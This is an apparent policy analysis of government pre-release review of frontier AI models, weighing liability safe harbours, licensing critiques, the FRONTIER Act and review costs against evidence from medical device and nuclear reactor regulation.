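A safe harbour that shields developers from some lawsuits may be the strongest incentive available for a voluntary scheme. If Heron's developer sees a 1 percent chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit, full protection is worth $20 million. Submission costs perhaps $5 million, so the developer will volunteer without any threat from the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that protecting a developer from lawsuits usually comes at the expense of the person who was harmed. If criminals use Heron to shut down a hospital, a patient who might have sued the developer gets nothing. The developer also has less reason to fix a danger that the reviewers overlooked. These problems are worst when a shallow review brings broad protection. A developer that passed the American hacking tests should not be immune when someone uses its model to make a pathogen, because nobody checked for that.

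American medical device law offers a rough model. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that the FDA's full approval process shields manufacturers from many injury lawsuits under state law. The lighter clearance that most devices go through gives them much less protection. An AI developer could similarly get protection only for the risks that reviewers examined, and only if it answered their questions truthfully. That protection should end if the developer changes the model significantly, or learns of a danger and does nothing. Courts could also treat a passed review as evidence of reasonable care without letting it decide the case, which would preserve some of the incentive and still allow victims to sue.

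### Has the United States already introduced licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After the suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. Conner concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only.

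Conner is particularly worried about abuse. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. Conner does not show that either has happened, but he points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models, which makes it harder to trust the security explanation.

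People with quite different politics have made similar criticisms of the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it to Semafor as a "de facto licensing regime". Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called it "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which does little to rebut these criticisms.

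Conner's description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. In one respect it even understates the problem, because a company that applies for an ordinary licence usually gets a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal, while these two had to wait for approval without any of them. The best reply to Conner is that two cases in one month don't make a system. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and no law requires the next developer to ask for approval. The government may also have had real security concerns that it couldn't discuss, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same.

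### Who should be able to stop a release

Lewis, whose goal is "no surprises", would leave the decision to developers. He argues in a CEPA article that an informal process, with timelines negotiated with industry, is easier to adjust than a regulation. That flexibility is valuable because a test can go out of date in a few months. But he doesn't say whether a company can ignore the result, how the company and the government would resolve a dispute, or which law would let the government insist on changes.

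Sexton wants review to be mandatory, and models that fail would not be released. He compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear power, and he objects to a system from which developers can withdraw whenever they like. He also wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and reversible, and he would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. He acknowledges that government reviewers can be slow and that a future White House could misuse the power for reasons other than safety. He denies that he wants to give the government a standing veto, because he thinks it already has one, but his proposal is clearly still a veto, although it has better rules.

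Much of this dispute depends on whether a voluntary scheme can stay voluntary. If officials will accept a developer's refusal, Lewis's approach is less burdensome and easier to correct. The events of June suggest that they won't accept a refusal when they are frightened. They will look for another law to use, and that law may set no deadline and allow almost no appeal. This is a fairly strong argument for giving the government a limited power in advance. Requiring permission for every frontier model would be a much larger step, which this argument doesn't justify.

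Anthropic, the company with the most obvious grievance, also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants Congress to set out a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A large developer can cope with such a process more easily than a small one, so Anthropic's support isn't conclusive.

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July, takes a middle course. According to BillTrack50, private verifiers would regularly assess only the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce would issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to Sexton. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or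 report incidents.

| Proposal | Is review mandatory? | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Government agencies | Nobody under the order, but Commerce has used export controls |
| Lewis | No, with penalties for wrongly failing to submit | A technical agency under White House direction | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the largest developers | Licensed private verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
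| Sexton | Yes | The Commerce Department's center or private verifiers | Whoever conducts the review, or the government on its advice |

Sexton's main objection is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. A verifier could find a danger on launch day and still meet the deadline by reporting it three days later. The bar for an emergency order is also high. Heron would add an estimated $0.3 billion of risk a year, which is serious but neither imminent nor clearly catastrophic, so the Secretary probably could not delay it even for a week. A hold of up to 14 days, as described above, for serious but unresolved doubts would fill that gap without requiring a licence for every model.

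The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

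## What review costs and whether it slows innovation

Even a short hold that ends with permission to launch takes staff time to answer questions and makes customers wait. People who argue about whether review slows innovation often lump the burdens of review together, but different people bear them, and some are much easier to measure than others.

| Cost | Who bears it | What outsiders can measure for AI today |
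|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent on answers | The developer | Very little, because developers don't publish their hours |
| Delay to release | The developer and its customers | The number of days, but not what each day is worth |
| Projects never started | Everyone who would have used them | Almost nothing |
| The reviewer's budget | Taxpayers, or developers if they pay fees | Roughly, from public figures |

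For example, it is public that GPT-5.6's restricted preview lasted 13 days, but only OpenAI knows how much money it lost in that time. It probably recovered some of that money later, since a customer who wanted the model in June could still buy it in July.

To measure whether review slows innovation, researchers have to compare companies that face a rule with similar ones that don't, because projects that never start leave no record. There are too few frontier AI developers for that comparison. Even in medicine the evidence is thin. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a research review, finds that until 2026 the claim that slow European approvals reduce innovation rested largely on manufacturers' own accounts. Two studies then added to the evidence. One is another survey of manufacturers. The other is an economic model, which estimates that three extra years of patent protection for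 the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 percent. That estimate depends heavily on the model's inputs.

### Estimates of compliance cost

Few cost estimates have been published for AI. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written for policymakers in the last month of negotiations over the Act, estimates that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. It compares the estimated cost of developing a cutting-edge model with the cost of meeting the European Parliament's proposed rules, the most demanding version under negotiation. The memo describes its assumptions as very conservative, meaning that they should overstate the cost.

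The memo also recommends stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so its writers had a reason to welcome a low number. It predates the final Act and the code of practice. Even an accurate estimate of compliance costs wouldn't include sales lost to delay or projects never started.

No comparable estimate seems to be public for California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The extra cost is probably small for the largest developers, which were already writing safety frameworks and system cards before the laws required them.

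Industry estimates of review costs can be too high, because companies that want lighter review have a reason to report high costs. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies, in which the reported average cost of getting through FDA review was $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. A vetting authority could get better figures if it asked every developer to log its hours during a review and published the median.

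### The same review for a large and a small developer

Suppose two developers go through an identical review. The large one has invested $1 billion in its model and loses $1 million for each day of delay, like Heron's developer. The small one has invested $20 million and loses $20,000 a day. The figures are invented, except for the $168 cost of each test run, which was the median cost of a successful run in the British institute's hardest hacking test.

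| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Three person-years of staff time | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Ten tests of 300 runs each | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Outside evaluators and lawyers | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Ten days of delay | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | $13 million | $3.2 million |
| Share of the investment | 1.3% | 16% |

If *F* is the fixed cost of answering, *I* is the investment in the model and *d* is the cost of delay as a share of that investment, the burden is

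*F*/*I* + *d*.

In this example, delay costs each developer 1 percent of its investment, because daily losses grow with a developer's size. The fixed cost is $3 million for both, which is 0.3 percent of the large investment and 15 percent of the small one. The large developer would therefore gain most from a faster review, and the small one would gain most from a shorter list of questions. If giving less detail, as the EU code allows, cut the small developer's fixed cost to $1 million, its total cost would fall from 16 to 6 percent of its investment.

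The problem is worse than the table shows, partly because a small company may have to borrow money to pay its staff while it waits. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a company that releases four models a year could pay the fixed cost four times, whereas the maker of a heart valve might sell the same design for a decade. Rules that let a developer reuse an earlier assessment are therefore worth more in AI than in medicine.

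If the small developer's model can help someone make a pathogen, $3.2 million is a modest price for finding out. A harmless model might need only the short screen, which would cost perhaps $20,000, or 0.1 percent of the investment.

### Being first costs more

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on how review affects innovation, because the FDA has kept records for decades and has changed its rules for some devices but not others. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied approvals of high-risk devices from 1977 to 2007. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer under review than the next company's version. In contrast, the first drug in a market gets approval slightly faster than the second.

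According to *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the journal version of Stern's paper, the delay adds more than 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the added cost at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million.

Stern found little support for the idea that the delay comes from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. Starting in 1997, it put some redesigned versions in new product categories. Reviewers had known the basic technology for years by then, but the first device in each of these categories still took longer to approve.

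Having written criteria for what an application should contain seems to matter more. Companies first applied for approval of drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, in 2002. The FDA published its criteria for judging them in 2008, after it had approved four. Later applicants waited 6.1 months less, or about 40 percent, across nine types of device for which the agency published such guidance.

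This is good evidence for clearer review but not for lighter review, because the devices stayed in the strictest class. The sample was small, at nine types of device, and the guidance came after several approvals, so some of the gain may reflect reviewers' growing experience. Stern also did not measure whether faster approvals affected patients' safety.

Stern also found that among makers of heart and blood vessel devices, the share of companies short of money was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among later entrants. This fits the idea that a high cost of going first keeps small companies out, though they may also avoid new markets for other reasons.

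A delay of 7.2 months would do far more damage in AI than it did for pioneering devices. For those devices, it took up 16 to 21 percent of the time they could expect to have the market to themselves, which implies a total of three to four years. Free models are only four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so a frontier AI developer could lose its entire lead while waiting. Guidance that arrives six years after the first application would be useless. AI reviewers would have to publish their criteria before the first review and base them on kinds of evidence, such as the number of attempts in a test, because a description of today's models would soon be out of date.

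### What happened when review got lighter

Rogers looked at devices that the FDA moved to a less demanding class. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence. Manufacturers of Class II devices usually have to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and manufacturers of Class I devices generally just register their factories. Rogers compared the devices that moved with similar ones that did not, and checked that the two groups had followed the same trends before the move.

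| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Types of device that moved | 12 | 56 |
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more in some comparisons, but no significant change in the preferred one |
| New companies entering | 600% more | 72% more |
| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm to patients | No significant change, though hospitalisations may have risen | 61 to 71% fewer hospitalisations |

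The 600 percent increase started from a low base. The number of new companies entering the market for a given type of device rose from about one every ten years to about seven.

The fall in hospitalisations is surprising, since companies in Class I faced almost no review before sale. Rogers attributes it to greater exposure to lawsuits. While a device was in Class II, its manufacturer could often defend itself in court by pointing to the FDA's clearance, and the move to Class I removed that defence. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose manufacturers had already lost the defence, and Rogers found no detectable change in their safety. This is a reason to be wary of safe harbours, because protection from lawsuits may remove a stronger reason for care than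 the review provides.

These results support lighter review for mature products. The FDA chose devices it already considered relatively safe for lighter review, and the effect on safety depended on age. By Rogers' estimate, a move from Class III to II tends to improve safety once a type of device has existed for about 30 years, and a move from Class II to I after about 63 years. A frontier model may be out of date within 30 weeks, so the closest AI equivalent to a mature device is probably a routine update to a model that reviewers have already examined, or a model well behind the frontier. The liability argument also fails for the worst harms, because no developer could pay the damages from a pandemic.

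The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft, Rogers (2023) reported a tenfold increase in new companies after the move from Class III to II, and a 40 percent fall in the price of related procedures. The draft's price data covered five types of device at one regional hospital system, and the price effect disappeared when Rogers switched to a national database. The results on innovation have varied more in size than in direction.

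There is also evidence that strict testing can be worth its cost. The economists Grennan and Town compared American rules for medical devices with the less demanding European ones. Testing raises costs and delays sales, but it also teaches buyers which products work. Using an economic model fitted to the data, they couldn't distinguish the American level of testing from the level with the greatest total benefit, and they estimated that Europe would have gained from more testing. According to Rogers, they studied high-risk heart devices, so the two findings are compatible. Testing can be worthwhile when a product is new and dangerous, but become wasteful once everyone knows how it fails.

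### NuScale and the half-billion-dollar application

NuScale Power, an American company, applied to the NRC for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* reports that, by the company's figures, preparing the application cost over $500 million and took more than 2 million hours of labour. That is about 1,000 people working for a year. An executive quoted by Fortune (2023) also counted over 2 million pages of supporting material.

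NuScale's chief executive told Congress that the company's owners had spent about $500 million to prepare its application to the NRC, according to Greentech Media. Most of that money had probably been spent before the NRC asked its first question, and a good part of it presumably paid for design and testing that a responsible company would have done anyway.

The main burden of the questions is the time they take. According to its published schedule, the NRC received the application on 6 January 2017. Its staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, and certification followed in January 2023, six years after the application arrived.

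The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes several problems with the review of NuScale's reactor. The staff met their 42-month schedule for the safety review, but they never gave NuScale an estimate of how much staff time it would take, and they exceeded their own internal estimates. Because separate branches handled separate chapters, reviewers didn't always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, and some put a lot of effort into minor issues. The staff sent most of their questions before the agency had finished tightening its rules on what staff may ask.

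NuScale caused some of the delay itself. It filed before finishing the pipe design, and it kept changing a new type of emergency cooling valve while reviewers studied it. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer each question within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60, then met that deadline only about 70 percent of the time.

NuScale later asked for a formal way to appeal when it disagreed with NRC staff about what a rule required. It said the burden grew from one applicant to the next without anyone checking whether safety improved. The NRC refused, arguing that appeals would take considerable time and money and that applicants could already complain to senior managers or the commissioners. The request is still reasonable, because an applicant may hesitate to complain about the staff who are judging its design.

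NuScale blamed its difficulties largely on the NRC's limited experience with this kind of reactor, according to Reuters Events' *NuScale outlines ‘challenges’ faced in meeting NRC regulations on SMR design*. But Utility Dive reports that the company also said it had received far fewer questions than other applicants, so other reactor reviews may have been more demanding.

NuScale's experience supports clearer review, with questions tied to risk and a finished design at the start. It provides no evidence about lighter review, because nobody tried a lower standard. It is also a single case with no comparison group. The closest comparison is NuScale's second design, which the NRC approved on 29 May 2025, about two months ahead of its July target. But the staff knew the technology by then, and the second approval was of a different and probably easier kind.

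A 42-month review is too slow for frontier AI, since a model would be several generations old by the end. A certified reactor design can earn money for decades, but a model usually has to do so within months. Two of the NRC's lessons would still help AI reviewers and add little to the cost of a review. Before starting, the reviewer should give the developer an estimate of the hours needed, and the developer should list every part of the model that is still likely to change.

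### Strictness and unpredictability

A review is strict if it requires a lot of evidence, and unpredictable if developers can't tell in advance what evidence they will need, how long the decision will take or what could go wrong. People who complain about regulation tend to confuse the two.

Suppose one country holds every model for ten days. Another approves nine in ten models immediately and holds the remaining one for 100 days. The average delay is ten days in both. In the first country, a developer can submit its model ten days earlier and prepare the launch while it waits, so the review may cost it almost nothing. In the second, the developer can't plan around the delay because it doesn't know whether its model will be held. A small company with enough cash for 60 days has a one in ten chance of running out of money, and its investors may decide not to fund the model at all.

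Stern's study of guidance mostly measures the effect of predictability, while Rogers's study of moves between device classes mostly measures the effect of strictness. The two effects aren't fully separated, because a less strict class also tends to have simpler rules. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their applications by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. Both groups faced the same standard, so part of the old burden may have been needing to know how to deal with the agency. In a simulation in his 2023 draft, Rogers estimated that narrowing this experience gap could raise the number of new devices by up to 63 percent.

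Companies say much the same. HealthExec's *Study* describes research that gathered device makers' views and concluded that the FDA should make predictability a top priority. The researchers recommended more guidance documents. People interviewed for *Stuck in translation*, on digital health, complained that some rules were missing and that existing ones were too complicated. Companies have a stake in how they are regulated, but they don't simply ask for fewer rules.

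A predictable review can still be expensive. If approval requires a $75 million clinical trial, the company has to pay for it however clearly the FDA explains the requirement. An AI authority that publishes its deadlines and criteria will remove the costs of unpredictability, but it will still have to justify how much evidence it demands.

### What it costs not to review

A fair comparison also has to count the drawbacks of having no review, including the risk to developers of sudden intervention. Sexton argues that arbitrary decisions slow innovation, and points out that the government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although the two had similar abilities. Unless the government publishes its reasons, developers can't predict how it will treat them.

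At $1 million a day, the 19 days that users spent without Fable 5 would have cost a company like Heron's developer $19 million, more than the $13 million for the large developer's full review. But if avoiding a suspension were the only benefit, a $13 million review would be worthwhile only if it prevented a $19 million suspension more than two-thirds of the time, and most models are never suspended. Sexton's claim is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect, and he also wants mandatory review for other reasons.

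The stronger argument for review is the harm it could prevent. By the earlier estimate, Heron would add $300 million of risk a year, or $150 million over six months of use. A $13 million review would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by about 9 percent. But honest estimates of Heron's risk differ by a factor of 100,000, so this calculation mainly shows that whether a review pays for itself depends on the model, and it never would for a model that can do no serious harm.

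The developer can't be expected to make this calculation for everyone else, because it pays the $13 million while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they avoided an attack. But the developer also bears some of the costs when something goes wrong. For example, six days of OpenAI's search through its agents' old records cost at least as much as all the staff time, tests and outside help in the example above.

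The cost of lost trust is harder to estimate, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI. A hospital can't test whether Heron is safe, so it may buy from a famous company instead, or buy nothing. A credible review could help a small developer more than a large one, because customers have less reason to trust a name they don't know. Rogers cites this as the main argument of people who think review encourages new companies. The argument holds only if the review is honest. As Sexton observes, a decision that depends on the developer's relationship with the White House gives customers no assurance about the model.

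### The reviewer's own budget

Even a sensible set of questions can be disproportionate if the reviewer has too little money. Sexton put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing center at $15 million in August 2026, and the Associated Press reported $10 million in November. The sources may be counting different things, so it isn't clear that the budget fell. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, somewhat more than the British institute gets. The America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act proposed the same figure.

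If the American center reviewed 15 models a year and did nothing else, $10 million would give it about $670,000 per model. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face records alone would have cost more than half of that. With $100 million, the center would have about $6.7 million per model, enough to repeat the important tests and send people to the developer's offices.

The EU's AI Office is better staffed. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that it had more than 140 employees before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement started. That would bring the total to about 180 if nobody left, though many of them work on matters other than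 frontier safety. The EU code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover at most 15 providers. If it covers that many, a safety unit of 40 has fewer than three people for each, and they also have to handle incidents and write guidance.

Too few staff make a review slow in a way that is easy to underestimate. Suppose that one team takes exactly 20 days per model and that 15 models a year arrive at random times. The team is busy for a share *ρ* of the year, which is 15 × 20 / 365, or about 82 percent. By a standard formula from queueing theory, the average wait before the review starts is

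20 × *ρ* / (2 × (1 − *ρ*)),

or about 46 days. A second team would cut the wait to about two days. Doubling the staff therefore reduces the queue by more than 90 percent without changing a single question. Without that team, the delay fails the test of necessity, because more staff could provide the same safety sooner.

Overworked reviewers may also ask worse questions, because asking for every document takes less time than reading the file to find which test result is missing.

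The extra $90 million a year that Sexton wants comes to $6 million for each of 15 models. If a day of delay costs $1 million, the extra funding would pay for itself by shortening each review by six days, even if reviewers found no more dangers. Taxpayers would pay while developers got much of the benefit, which is an argument for fees like those that drug companies pay the FDA. A flat fee of $6 million would cost the small developer 30 percent of its investment, so any fee should rise with a company's revenue.

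More money won't guarantee faster reviews, because qualified testers are hard to hire and a larger staff may ask more questions. A larger budget should therefore come with a time limit for each review, and the authority should publish the hours its staff spend on each one.
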